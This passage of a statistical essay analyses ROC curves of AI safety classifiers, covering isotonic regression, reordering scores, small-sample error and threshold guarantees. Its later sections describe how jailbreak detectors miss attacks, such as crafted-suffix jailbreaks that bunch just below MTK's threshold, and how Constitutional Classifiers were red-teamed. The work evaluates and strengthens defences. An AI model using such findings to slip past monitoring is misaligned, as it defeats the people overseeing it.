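Suppose the calibration set has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign messages, in the proportions of the four types. From the lowest score to the highest, the share of harmful messages is 10% for type A, 93.0% for C, 98.8% for D and 78.9% for B. Type B scores higher than D but is less often harmful, which breaks the rule, so the algorithm merges the two into a group with 700 harmful messages out of 785, or 89.2%. This is lower than C's 93.0%, so the algorithm adds C to the group, which then has 900 harmful messages out of 1,000, or 90%. Type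 A's 10% is lower than that, so the algorithm stops. The new score is 90% for types B, C and D, and 10% for type A.

The ROC curve of the new score goes through (10%, 90%), as the hull does, because the algorithm and the hull method are equivalent. *PAV and the ROC Convex Hull* (Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil, 2007) reported this equivalence, and *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (Berta, Bach and Jordan, 2023) proved it formally. The proof starts from a plot of the running count of harmful items against the running count of all items, in order of score. Isotonic regression fits the highest convex curve that stays on or below this plot, and the slopes of that curve are the probabilities. Rescaling and flipping the axes turns the plot into the ROC curve and the fitted curve into its hull.

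Isotonic regression produces ties, so the operator may still need random selection. A 2% budget falls inside the merged group, so the operator must flag a random fifth of the group or flag nothing. Unlike random selection alone, isotonic regression also gives every item an estimated probability of harm, which helps in deciding what deserves human review. That estimate applies to traffic with the same share of harmful items as the calibration set.

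Isotonic regression may tie two items that the original score had in the right order, but it never reverses a pair, which limits the damage it can do. Berta and colleagues tested this protection by calibrating a simple classifier of forest types with isotonic regression and with a method that could split the scores into bins and give each bin any probability, regardless of order. As the number of bins grew, the unrestricted method kept improving on the calibration set while getting worse on new data. Isotonic regression stopped adding bins at about the point where its error on new data was lowest.

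Isotonic regression still needs a fair amount of data. Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026), in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*, proved that n labelled items can produce at most about 0.88 × n^(2/3) different fitted values. For 10,000 items that is roughly 410, however finely the original classifier graded them. They also proved that the average gap between the fitted probability and the true one shrinks towards zero for any distribution of data. The guaranteed gap shrinks roughly as one over the sixth root of n, so halving it takes at least 64 times as many items. This is a worst case, and real data may behave much better. However, the average covers all traffic, so it can be small even when the fit is poor for the highest scores. An error of 50 percentage points across the top 1% of scores would add only half a point to the average, but an operator with a 1% budget works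 entirely within that top 1%.

### Reordering the score

The coin toss and isotonic regression both keep the original order or make it less precise, but a third repair changes it. If items scoring between 0.7 and 0.8 are more often harmful than those scoring above 0.8, the operator can flag the lower-scoring group first.

Medlock and colleagues show how to calculate the resulting curve from the old one alone. For a likelihood-ratio threshold c, they take every piece of the old curve with a slope of at least c and lay these pieces end to end, starting from the bottom left corner. The end of the last piece is a point on the new curve, and other values of c give the other points. In the misordered example with c = 10, the pieces for types D and C qualify. D adds 0.5% to the FPR and 40% to the TPR, and C adds 1.5% and 20%, so the new point is (2%, 60%). At the same FPR, the hull's TPR is only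 18%. To build a working test, the operator also needs to know which scores belong to each piece. The test then flags the scores of D and C and passes type B, which has the highest score.

Where the curve has a real dip, its slope varies, so reordering the pieces to put the steepest first lifts the curve above the hull. Across the dip, the hull is the straight line that the coin toss produces.

A cruder version reverses one band of scores and leaves the rest unchanged. This rotates the band's part of the ROC curve by half a turn, so each point below the straight line moves above it. Reversing the top three types in the example gives the order C, D, B, A. The table compares all the repairs.

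| Test on the misordered score | AUC | TPR at 0.5% FPR | TPR at 2% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary threshold | 0.8815 | 1.9% | 7.5% |
| Coin toss or isotonic regression | 0.9000 | 4.5% | 18% |
| Top three types reversed | 0.9185 | 6.7% | 60% |
| All types reordered by likelihood ratio | 0.9235 | 40% | 60% |

The last row equals the four-type ceiling only because the invented score gives each type its own value. If the classifier had given C and D the same score, reordering the scores could not have separated them.

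The table also assumes that the operator knows the likelihood ratios exactly. In practice the operator estimates them from counts, and reordering the bands can fit chance variation in those counts. If each of the ten invented items is its own band, every band with a harmful item has an infinite estimated ratio and every band with a benign item has a ratio of zero. The reordered curve is then perfect, as it would be even if the scores were random.

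Larger samples have the same problem if the bands are narrow. Suppose an operator has 1,000 benign items and divides the range of the top 10% of benign scores into 100 bands, each with 0.1% of benign traffic. On average, each band contains one benign item from the sample, but about 37 bands will contain none. If one of those bands contains a harmful item, a score in it will look like conclusive evidence of harm. If the operator flags all 37, the measured FPR is zero, but the true FPR is about 3.7%.

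Wide bands avoid most of this. With the four types as bands, 1,000 benign items would include about 5 of type D and 15 of type C. If the sample happened to include 3 or 7 of type D, the estimated ratio would be 133 or 57 instead of 80, which is inaccurate but still high enough to rank D first. The remaining safeguard is to choose the order on one set of labelled items and measure the curve on another. *Repairing concavities in ROC curves* (2005) tested inverting parts of the ranking on 23 public datasets. With two validation sets and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, the repair significantly improved results on more than half of the datasets and worsened them on only one. So reordering can work on real data, although these results don't directly show how well it works at an FPR of 0.1%, where benign examples are scarcest.

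### Curves that seem to fall

A non-concave ROC curve still never goes down. Lowering the threshold adds items to the flagged set and removes none, so neither the FPR nor the TPR can decrease. Gneiting and Vogel characterise ROC curves as exactly the curves that run from the bottom left corner to the top right without falling. When people say that a classifier's curve "isn't monotonic", the problem is usually that the likelihood ratio doesn't rise with the score as it should.

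If a plotted curve actually falls, its points come from different models, settings, test sets or prompts, not from moving one threshold through one set of scores.

Guards that consist of a general-purpose language model and a system prompt are a common source of such plots. The prompt describes the safety policy, and the model answers "block" or "allow". Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, note that many hosted models don't reveal the probabilities behind their answers, so there is no score to threshold. An operator who wants a different balance of errors has to write a different prompt, and each prompt gives a single point on the ROC plot. Their tests included GEPA and ProTeGi, two existing methods that tune a prompt for average performance, and their own methods, CPS and CRISP, which look for a prompt that keeps the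 share of missed attacks under a set limit. These are five of the results for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini on prompt injections:

| How the prompt was chosen | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 10% | 67% |
| CPS, at most 30% missed | 12% | 75% |
| CRISP, at most 20% missed | 14% | 89% |
| CPS, at most 10% missed | 16% | 94% |
| ProTeGi | 20% | 81% |

A line through these points would drop from 94% to 81% at the end because ProTeGi's prompt is worse than the CPS prompt above it on both rates. The drop isn't evidence of a misordered score, since no score underlies these points.

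The hull is still useful here. Choosing between the GEPA prompt and the CRISP prompt with a fair coin gives an FPR of 12% and a TPR of 78%. That TPR is three points higher than the 12% prompt's, even though no other single prompt in the tests matches the 12% prompt on both rates. A gap that small could be noise, but the general point is sound. *Convex Hull-Based Multi-objective Genetic Programming for Maximizing ROC Performance* (Wang, Emmerich and colleagues, 2013) uses it to argue that a search for good classifiers should aim for the hull instead of keeping every classifier that no single other classifier beats.

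Plotting software can also create a false dip in the curve. Provost and Fawcett warn that when several items have the same score, the curve depends on the order in which the program counts them. If it counts the benign ones first, it draws a flat step and then a climb, which looks non-concave. The correct curve crosses the whole tied group in one straight line. This matters for guards that report only a few severity levels, since most of their items are tied.

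An operator with several yes-or-no guards can do better than using one of them or choosing between them at random. Running two guards on every message gives four possible patterns of answers, each with its own likelihood ratio. Barreno, Cardenas and Tygar (2007), in *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers*, used the Neyman-Pearson lemma to prove that the best rule flags the patterns in order of that ratio. If both guards are sound, messages that both flag will probably come first, but messages that only the stricter guard flags could fall anywhere after that, depending on the data. The number of patterns doubles with each added guard, so ten guards have 1,024 patterns, and many of these would contain too few benign messages to estimate the ratio reliably.

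## How precisely can the curve be measured at a small false-positive budget?

A shortage of benign examples also limits how precisely the ROC curve can be measured. At a budget of 0.1%, a test set of 500 benign prompts produces 0.5 false positives on average, so the left end of the measured curve depends on one or two prompts, or on none. Chance creates dips in the curve that look just like those caused by a score that ranks prompts in the wrong order.

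### Why a sample gives a staircase

Any measured curve without tied scores is a staircase, like the curve of the ten invented items, and it is non-concave wherever it rises after a flat step. It is therefore concave only if every harmful item outscores every benign one, so that the curve goes straight up and then straight across. Any other sample gives a non-concave curve, even if the score is the exact likelihood ratio and the true curve is concave.

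Hajek and Kang (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Optimal Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves*, give a limit on how far the staircase is likely to stray. They use the Lévy distance, which is the smallest δ for which the measured curve fits between two copies of the true one, one shifted left and up by δ and the other shifted right and down by δ. With n₀ benign and n₁ harmful items,

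Pr(distance ≥ δ) ≤ 2 exp(−2n₀δ²) + 2 exp(−2n₁δ²)

With 1,000 items of each kind, the distance is below 4.7 percentage points at least 95% of the time. If the true curve is concave, the same bound holds for the hull of the measured curve, because taking the hull never increases the distance. In Hajek and Kang's simulations, the hull was slightly closer to the true curve than the measured curve was, although it tended to be too high.

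The bound covers the whole curve at once, which makes it weak at low false-positive rates. Its horizontal error of 4.7 points is larger than a 1% budget, so it can't rule out a TPR of zero at that budget. Shrinking δ to 0.1 points would take about 2.2 million items of each kind.

Hajek and Kang also derive a much more accurate estimate for when each item's exact likelihood ratio is known. It ignores the labels and splits each item between the two classes according to its ratio. In a balanced sample, an item with a ratio of 80 would count as about 1% of a benign item and 99% of a harmful one. The method works even if every item comes from the same class, which would be very useful when harmful examples are scarce, but nobody knows the exact ratios for real messages.

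### Assuming that the true curve is concave

If we assume that the true curve is concave, we can estimate it as the concave curve that makes the observed scores most probable. C. J. Lloyd proposed this constrained maximum-likelihood estimate in 2002. Tcheuko and Samuelson (2013), in *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model*, proved directly from the likelihood that it equals the hull.

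In one example, a radiologist rated breast lesions from 1 to 10. The radiologist rated 4 malignant lesions and no benign ones as 7, but rated 2 malignant and 3 benign ones as 8. The estimate merges the ratings from 6 to 8 into one group with 9 malignant and 4 benign lesions. Another merger among the lower ratings leaves six groups. The AUC rises from 0.662 to 0.685, and its estimated variance falls from 0.00289 to 0.00278.

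The area that the hull adds can make the AUC more accurate when ratings are coarse. In simulations with seven rating levels, the ordinary AUC was too low on average because rounding the scores discards information, and the hull's AUC was often closer to the true value. A classifier with finely graded scores loses almost nothing to rounding, so its hull's AUC is too high on average.

Tcheuko and Samuelson also checked the usual 95% confidence intervals for the constrained AUC. These mostly worked, but they missed the true value up to 12% of the time, rather than the intended 5%, when the AUC was 0.94, the scores had 16 levels and only 55 of the cases were diseased. Testing a good guard model on a few dozen harmful prompts is similar, because the AUC is high and there are few positive cases.

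One argument for assuming concavity is that a radiologist has no reason to give systematically lower ratings to images that contain a lesion, so any dip in the curve must be noise. This is plausible for radiologists, but developers can't take it for granted with a trained classifier. If the classifier does misorder some messages, constraining the estimated curve to be concave removes the evidence of that error.

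In *A placement-value based approach to concave ROC analysis*, Ghosal and Chen (2024) get a concave estimate without taking the hull, by fitting a smooth curve to placement values. The placement value of a harmful item is the share of benign items that outscore it. The TPR at a given FPR is the share of harmful items with a placement value no higher than that FPR. Their more flexible model did well in some simulations, with an average AUC of 0.863 against a true 0.869. In another, it averaged 0.768 against a true 0.842, despite 1,000 items in each class. A smooth curve can be further from the true curve than a staircase is, even though it looks more trustworthy.

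### Counting false alarms

At a threshold fixed in advance, the measured FPR is the fraction of benign prompts that the classifier flags. Five false alarms in 500 benign prompts give an FPR of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 2.3%. The true FPR could be well below a 1% budget or more than twice that budget.

Published false-alarm counts are often this small. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), which proposes a guard for encrypted prompts, reports how many of 1,805 benign prompts each of three existing guards rejected. The intervals in the last column are calculated from those counts.

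| Guard | False alarms | Measured FPR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| JBShield | 1 | 0.06% | 0.001% to 0.3% |
| GradSafe | 3 | 0.17% | 0.03% to 0.5% |
| Llama Guard | 33 | 1.83% | 1.3% to 2.6% |

Llama Guard clearly raises more false alarms than the other two. GradSafe's measured rate is three times JBShield's, but three false alarms against one is no real evidence of a difference. If a guard raises no false alarms on n benign prompts, its true FPR could still be as high as about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes 3,000 benign prompts with no false alarms.

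The number of benign items needed to measure an FPR to within a given margin, with 95% confidence, is roughly

n₀ = 1.96² × FPR × (1 − FPR) / margin²

Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 15,000 benign items, of which about 15 would be false alarms. Measuring it to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 380,000 items.

The TPR at a given budget is harder to pin down, because both classes contribute error. The harmful sample may be unrepresentative, and the benign sample may put the threshold in the wrong place. Beare and Shi, in *An improved bootstrap test of density ratio ordering*, restate a large-sample result from which the variance of the measured TPR follows:

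variance = TPR × (1 − TPR) / n₁ + slope² × FPR × (1 − FPR) / n₀

For the two bell curves two standard deviations apart, the true TPR at an FPR budget of 1% is 37.2%, and the slope of the ROC curve there is 14.2. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the FPR therefore shifts the TPR by about 1.4 points.

| Benign items | Harmful items | 95% margin on the TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | ±13 points |
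| 500 | 10,000 | ±12 points |
| 10,000 | 500 | ±5 points |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | ±3 points |

Collecting twenty times as many benign prompts cuts the margin of error here by more than half, but the same increase in attacks barely reduces it. Benign prompts are also much easier to find.

These figures assume independent items. If 500 prompts come from 50 templates, they may carry little more information than 50 prompts would. Rerunning a detector with new random seeds doesn't measure sampling error unless the test prompts also change. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.914 ± 0.000 over five seeds for one detector. The AUC barely changes between seeds, but a fresh set of prompts could easily change it more.

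### Telling a real dip from noise

The bootstrap is a common way to estimate sampling error. It draws new samples from the test set with replacement, computes an ROC curve for each, and measures how much the curves vary. *An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis* (2024) describes a band that runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the TPR at each FPR. Such a band has about a 95% chance of containing the true curve at any one FPR, but a lower chance of containing the whole curve.

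A dip involves several points on the curve, so testing whether it is real requires a confidence band that holds for the whole curve at once. *Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves and Confidence Bands for Support Vector Machines* (2018) makes the band wide enough that 95% of the resampled curves lie entirely inside it. If no concave curve fits inside such a band, the dip is probably real.

That method and the one in *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves* (2026) both leave out the extreme left end of the curve, where the estimates are least stable. The user chooses where the band starts, but a band that starts at an FPR of 1% doesn't cover an operator's budget of 0.1%. Resampling can't make up for missing data, since resampling the scores of 500 benign prompts never produces a score above the highest of the 500.

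Statisticians have also developed formal tests of concavity, which measure the gap between the curve and its hull, for example as an area, and multiply it by √(n₀n₁/(n₀ + n₁)) to allow for the sample size. *Nonparametric Tests of Density Ratio Ordering* (2014) compares the result with a fixed critical value, which a score unrelated to harm would exceed 5% of the time. The true curve of such a score is the diagonal, and a straight line produces larger chance dips than a curve that bends. Beare and Shi point out that the test therefore almost never reports a false dip when the true curve bends everywhere, but also misses many real ones. Their version estimates where the true curve is straight and uses the bootstrap to set the critical value accordingly. In their simulations, it detected real dips far more often in samples of moderate size.

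A test based on area can overlook a dip at the far left, because such a dip barely changes the area. An operator who suspects that the highest scores are misordered can instead choose two bands of scores in advance and compare their likelihood ratios. For example, the misordered classifier scored general questions about dangerous subjects (type B) above disguised requests (type D). In a sample of 1,000 benign and 1,000 harmful messages, we would expect type B to include 80 benign and 300 harmful messages, and type D to include 5 benign and 400 harmful ones. The likelihood ratio for type D would then be 21 times that for type B, with a 95% interval from about 9 to 53, so the dip can't plausibly be noise. The mild dip from two bell curves of unequal spread, which lay below an FPR of 0.8%, would be much harder to confirm. By a rough calculation, that would take about 10,000 benign items.

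### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

An operator who only wants to stay within a false-positive budget can use quantile calibration instead of measuring the whole curve. This method ranks n benign items by score and puts the threshold at the k-th highest score. A new benign message from the same source is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so its chance of scoring above the threshold is k/(n + 1), or less if there are ties. This holds for any distribution of scores.

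With 500 benign items and a 1% budget, the operator can set the threshold at the fifth-highest benign score, which gives an expected FPR of 5/501, or just under 1%. A 0.1% budget needs at least 999 benign items, because with fewer the operator can guarantee staying within the budget only by flagging nothing.

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. For a threshold set at the fifth-highest of 500 scores, the true FPR falls between 0.3% and 2.0% for 95% of those sets, and it exceeds 1% for about 44% of them. An operator who wants to be 95% sure of staying within 1% has to use the second-highest score, which lowers the average FPR to 0.4% and reduces detection. More benign data lets the operator use more of the budget with the same confidence. With 10,000 benign items, the operator could use the 84th-highest score and average 0.84%.

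Conformal methods express the same idea as a p-value:

p = (1 + number of benign calibration items that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

The system flags a message if p is no larger than the budget. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), which tests whether a service runs the model it advertises, breaks ties at random to make the error rate exact. Without randomisation, p can take only discrete values. In an example from *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026), testing at a level of 2.5% is the same as testing at 2%, so part of the budget goes unused.

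All of these guarantees assume that calibration items and new messages are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. New kinds of traffic can break that assumption. The guarantees also don't cover how much harmful content is detected, and even a score unrelated to harm can meet any false-positive budget in this way.

### An audit of default thresholds

Guard models usually come with a default threshold and no guarantee of this kind. *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi, 2026) audited five of them: Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI's moderation service, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4. It used paraphrases of 150 benign prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two collections of harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals. At their default thresholds, the guards rejected between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer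 borderline prompts, so a typical user would see different rates.

The audit assumes that a benign prompt and its paraphrases are exchangeable. If so, the prompt's score should be equally likely to take any rank among theirs, but the ranks were clearly uneven for all five guards. Punjabi then gave each prompt its own threshold, based on its paraphrases. This cut the FPR by a factor of up to 7.7, to 11–23%, but detection on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, also fell, from 36–100% to 10–42%.

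With per-prompt thresholds, four of the five guards detected only 10% to 14% of the attacks, about the same share as they flagged among benign prompts. Llama Guard 4 still detected 42%. This is an unusual test because paraphrases of a harmful request are normally harmful too, so a guard that correctly gives all of them high scores won't necessarily rank the original above the rest. The result shows how much the scores depend on wording, but not how many attacks the guards would catch with a single well-chosen threshold for all prompts.

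Some newer guards are hardly affected by such changes. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) translated the user's request in records of AI agents at work and found no significant change in the FPR or TPR of Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Sonnet 5. Translation made no significant difference to Gemini because it was judging the agent's actions from the rest of the record. Deleting the request didn't change its verdict in any of the 3,660 comparisons.

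### How Anthropic chose its thresholds

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic set the thresholds of an earlier safeguard. The first prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on nearly all questions in a field. But it also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, too much for practical use.

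The improved system had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The developers tried many combinations of the two thresholds and kept the one with the highest TPR on a set of jailbreak attempts, provided that the whole system stayed within three limits:

- at most 0.5 points more false positives than the unguarded model on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations;
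- an FPR of at most 5% on single-turn WildChat prompts;
- at most 5 points more false positives than the unguarded model on OR-Bench.

This is Neyman and Pearson's criterion applied to pairs of thresholds. The search doesn't necessarily find the best test on the two scores, because the likelihood-ratio test might pass an exchange with one high score and flag another with two moderate ones. The chosen pair's measured TPR is also likely to be slightly too high, since a search over many pairs favours pairs that did well by chance.

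Sharma and colleagues measured refusals on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which gives an interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points. With the classifiers, the model blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from training, compared with 14% for the model alone.

Cunningham and colleagues report that the system Anthropic had by January 2026 flagged 0.05% of a month's production traffic, and that its classifiers needed only 3.5% of the previous generation's computing power. The new design explains only part of the drop from 0.38%. When the researchers retested the older design with thresholds set for a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic.

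A small FPR is fairly easy to measure on production traffic. There are plenty of messages, and almost all are benign, so the flag rate is close to the FPR even without labels. Missed attacks are much harder to count. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the new system and 13 in 695,000 on the older design. The new system's rate is less than a third as high, but if the two were equally robust and attempts were independent, a result at least this favourable to the new system would still occur about 15% of the time.

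## What makes the curves of real safety classifiers non-concave?

Random dips in a measured ROC curve shrink as the test set grows. The dips that remain come from how the classifier assigns scores, and results for real detectors suggest five causes.

A single threshold can be enough to show that a classifier's ROC curve isn't concave. A concave ROC curve never falls below the diagonal, so if the classifier flags a smaller share of harmful items than of benign ones at some threshold, and the gap is too large to be chance, its curve can't be concave.

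### Attacks that all score alike

Tehabsim and colleagues, whose study supplied some of the earlier examples of misleading AUCs, compared four detectors that use a model's internal signals:

- MTK follows a prompt's activations from layer to layer.
- GradSafe looks at gradients, which describe how the model's weights would have to change to make a given answer more likely. It compares a prompt's gradients with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
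- HiddenDetect measures how closely the activations resemble those that precede a refusal.
- The fourth is a linear probe.

A fifth detector, the baseline, uses only the text's perplexity, which measures how improbable the words are according to a language model's probabilities. The researchers ran all five on four chat models and twelve published attack families. They set the thresholds on about 1,000 prompts from real users and measured the FPR on another 500. The table gives the range across the four models, with each model's result averaged over the twelve families.

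| Detector | AUC | TPR at 1% budget | TPR at 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.912–0.962 | 13–37% | 55–74% |
| GradSafe | 0.786–0.947 | 18–22% | 35–70% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591–0.930 | 1–27% | 9–53% |
| Linear probe | 0.881–0.950 | 19–42% | 40–71% |
| Perplexity | 0.521–0.595 | 9–17% | 12–25% |

The table isn't a fair ranking, because the researchers had to adapt GradSafe and HiddenDetect to some of the models. But in 11 of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a model, the detector caught under 20% of at least one sizeable attack family at the 5% budget, even though its AUC on that family was 0.85 or more.

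The clearest case is the one mentioned earlier, MTK on Llama-2 against attacks that append a crafted suffix to a harmful request, where the AUC is 0.942. MTK catches 11.4% of these attacks at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at an FPR of 7.6%. So 57 of the 500 attacks score above the stricter threshold, and the other 443 fall in the narrow band between the two thresholds. Of the 500 benign prompts, 27 score above the band and only 11 fall inside it.

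Above the band, the likelihood ratio is 11.4/5.4, or about 2. Inside the band, it is 88.6/2.2, or about 40. The slope of the curve therefore rises from about 2 to about 40, which produces a large dip. The dip has little effect on the AUC, because every attack outscores at least 92.4% of the benign prompts, and that alone guarantees an AUC of at least 0.924.

Other tests on the same score would do far better:

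| Test | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary threshold | 5.4% | 11.4% |
| Coin toss between flagging nothing and the looser threshold | 5.4% | 71% |
| Flagging only the band | 2.2% | 89% |

The coin toss applies the looser threshold to 71% of the messages (5.4/7.6), so it catches 71% of the attacks. For comparison, two bell curves of equal spread with an AUC of 0.942 would be 2.22 standard deviations apart, and an ordinary threshold would catch 73% of the attacks at the same FPR.

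The band contains only 11 benign prompts, so its true FPR could plausibly lie anywhere from 1.1% to 3.9%. The likelihood ratio inside the band is about 19 times the ratio above it, with a rough 95% interval from 9 to 40. That interval is somewhat too narrow because we chose the band after seeing the curve, but chance is still unlikely to explain the difference. The exact TPR at the 5% budget is much less certain. A slightly different calibration sample could have put the threshold at the bottom of the band instead of the top, and MTK would then have appeared to catch everything.

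The 500 attacks also share one underlying request, so they are far from independent. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built 850 new prompts with the same kind of template and suffix but a different request in each. MTK caught 11.2% of them at the 5% budget, and 93.5% after the researchers removed only the suffix. On Llama-3, the same change raised detection from 0.7% to 96.9%. The suffix evidently pulls the scores of very different requests below the threshold.

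Flagging only the band and passing everything above it would work badly on the other attack families. At the 5% budget, MTK on Llama-2 catches 93.6% of a family of evolved jailbreak templates and 96.3% of jailbreaks collected in the wild. These detected attacks score above the band, so a rule that flags only the band would catch at most 6.4% of the first family and 3.7% of the second. Flagging both the band and everything above it is the same as lowering the threshold, and gives an FPR of 7.6%. The band can also move when the model or MTK's reference prompts change.

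The failure is more extreme on Llama-3, where MTK flags 16 of the 500 benign prompts but only 1 of the 500 suffix attacks. That point is well below the diagonal, although the AUC for that family is 0.918. In 11 of the 16 pairings, the TPR for this family is below the FPR at the 5% budget. A few of these gaps are small enough to be noise, but most are not.

### Scores that measure something other than harm

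MTK scores prompts with an isolation forest, an algorithm that splits data at random and gives high scores to items that a few splits can separate from the rest. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, trained the forest only on benign prompts so that it would need no examples of jailbreaks. At each layer, MTK ranks 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts by how close their activations are to the new prompt's, then averages the ranks of the ten nearest benign ones. The forest scores the sequence of averages, one per layer, by how much it differs from those of benign prompts.

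Such a score measures how unusual a prompt is. In the lemma's notation, it ranks prompts roughly by how small p₀(x) is, while the best test ranks them by p₁(x)/p₀(x). The two rankings are guaranteed to agree if p₁(x) is the same for every prompt, meaning that attacks are spread evenly over all possible prompts. But real attacks cluster, and many unusual prompts are harmless, so the rankings can differ.

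Suppose we add a type E to the four message types, for harmless oddities such as pasted error logs. It makes up 0.3% of benign messages and 0.1% of harmful ones, so its likelihood ratio is 0.33. Type E is rarer in benign traffic than type D, the disguised requests, so a detector of unusual messages ranks it first. At a false-positive rate of 0.3%, this detector catches 0.1% of harmful messages. A detector that flagged type D first would catch 24% at the same false-positive rate.

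The suffix attacks show that a prompt can be unusual in a way unrelated to malice. Zhang and colleagues expected benign prompts to stay close to benign references and so have low ranks at every layer, and jailbreaks to have higher ranks at some layers. On three of the four models, Tehabsim and colleagues found the reverse for suffix attacks, which had fewer malicious references ahead of their nearest benign neighbours than benign prompts did. The average rank can't fall below 5.5, its value when all ten nearest references are benign, so attacks near that floor would have similar rank sequences and similar scores. That may be why they bunch in a band, though the study doesn't test this directly.

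Perplexity also measures unusualness, but of the text. Crafted suffixes usually look like gibberish, and on three of the four models the perplexity baseline caught every suffix attack at the 1% budget. On Llama-2, its FPR at that setting was 0.6%. Over the other eleven families, its AUC on Llama-2 averaged 0.535, little better than guessing, because most of those attacks are fluent. Running perplexity alongside MTK is a safer fix for the suffix family than a band rule, because it adds at most 0.6 points to the FPR and still flags every attack that MTK catches.

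HiddenDetect gives a prompt a high score when the model's activations point towards a refusal, but a successful jailbreak is a prompt that the model doesn't refuse. On Llama-3 its AUC for the suffix family is 0.090, so a random benign prompt outscores a random attack 91% of the time. Tehabsim and colleagues call this a ranking failure, and distinguish it from operating-point failures such as MTK's, where most attacks outrank most benign prompts but still score below the threshold. Both kinds of failure bend the curve below the diagonal, but a high AUC rules out only ranking failures.

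### Scores that pile up at zero and one

Many guards are language models that write a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". The score is the probability that the model assigns to "unsafe" as the verdict. Some of these guards write out their reasoning first, which often settles the verdict before the score is taken and leaves the score close to zero or one. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from a reasoning guard for text and images were at zero or one. When its false-positive rate was limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

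In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) had already studied this effect by running the same models with and without reasoning. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on a safety dataset that includes written reasoning, then tested it on nine sets of prompts and answers. With reasoning, the model caught 76.9% of harmful items at its default threshold and had an FPR of 15.3%. At an FPR of 1%, it caught 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without.

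Reasoning made the models more accurate overall. In one comparison, a Llama model without reasoning wrongly flagged 1,095 safe items. Reasoning corrected 705 of these and introduced 63 new false alarms, leaving 453. But the remaining false alarms have extreme scores. Chegini and colleagues stopped the reasoning after each word and measured the probability of an "unsafe" verdict. For one safe prompt, it rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning continued, and the average over many false alarms rose similarly. A strict threshold has to be set above the scores of these errors, and few harmful items score higher.

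Fine-tuning seems to cause much of the drop in detection with reasoning. Before fine-tuning, the gap was much smaller, with the same model catching 29.5% at a 1% FPR with reasoning and 31.8% without. Reasoning can also improve detection. On one test of whether answers about COVID-19 were faithful to their sources, a reasoning model caught 70.6% of the errors at a 1% FPR, against 26.6% without reasoning.

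*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) reports a similar gap between two guards. At a 1% false positive rate, a small classifier that outputs only labels had a true positive rate of 44.8%, while a reasoning guard trained on the same data had one of 10.1%. The two have different architectures, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning as cleanly. Na points out that no rescaling of the scores could close the gap.

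Saturated scores don't necessarily make a curve non-concave. Tied scores produce straight segments, and *A Bipartite Ranking Approach to the Two-Sample Problem* (2023) notes that any range of scores with a constant likelihood ratio does too. If a guard scored every item zero or one, its curve would be concave as long as a score of one was better evidence of harm than a score of zero, but the guard would perform poorly at low false-positive rates.

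Misordering would put the curve below that straight line. We can check this roughly using Chegini and colleagues' results for the fine-tuned model with reasoning. The third column below gives the TPR at an FPR of 5% on the straight line from the bottom left corner to the model's default operating point.

| Test set | FPR and TPR at default threshold | TPR at 5% FPR on the line | Measured TPR at 5% FPR |
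|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 6.7%, 88.4% | 66% | 74.3% |
| SafeRLHF | 23.8%, 52.7% | 11% | 8.8% |
| XSTest | 17.9%, 97.4% | 27% | 2.6% |
| HarmBench | 44.1%, 89.0% | 10% | 0.4% |

On ToxicChat, the order of the high scores is still informative. On SafeRLHF, the model does about as well as if it had flagged its own positives at random. On XSTest and HarmBench, its results are far below the line that this random flagging would produce, and even below the diagonal. Safe items may have the highest scores in these two datasets, but a group of tied scores containing more than 5% of the safe items would give similar numbers, because a plain threshold can't flag only part of the group. The full curve would show which explanation is right, provided that the software draws ties as straight lines.

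The answer matters because the two problems have different repairs. An operator can reorder scores that are in the wrong order, but ties require another score because tied scores contain no order to recover. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning takes little extra compute, and for Qwen2.5-7B it gave a TPR of 34.3% at a 1% FPR, compared with 21.7% with reasoning alone and 33.5% without. Most of the gain over reasoning alone comes from including the score without reasoning.

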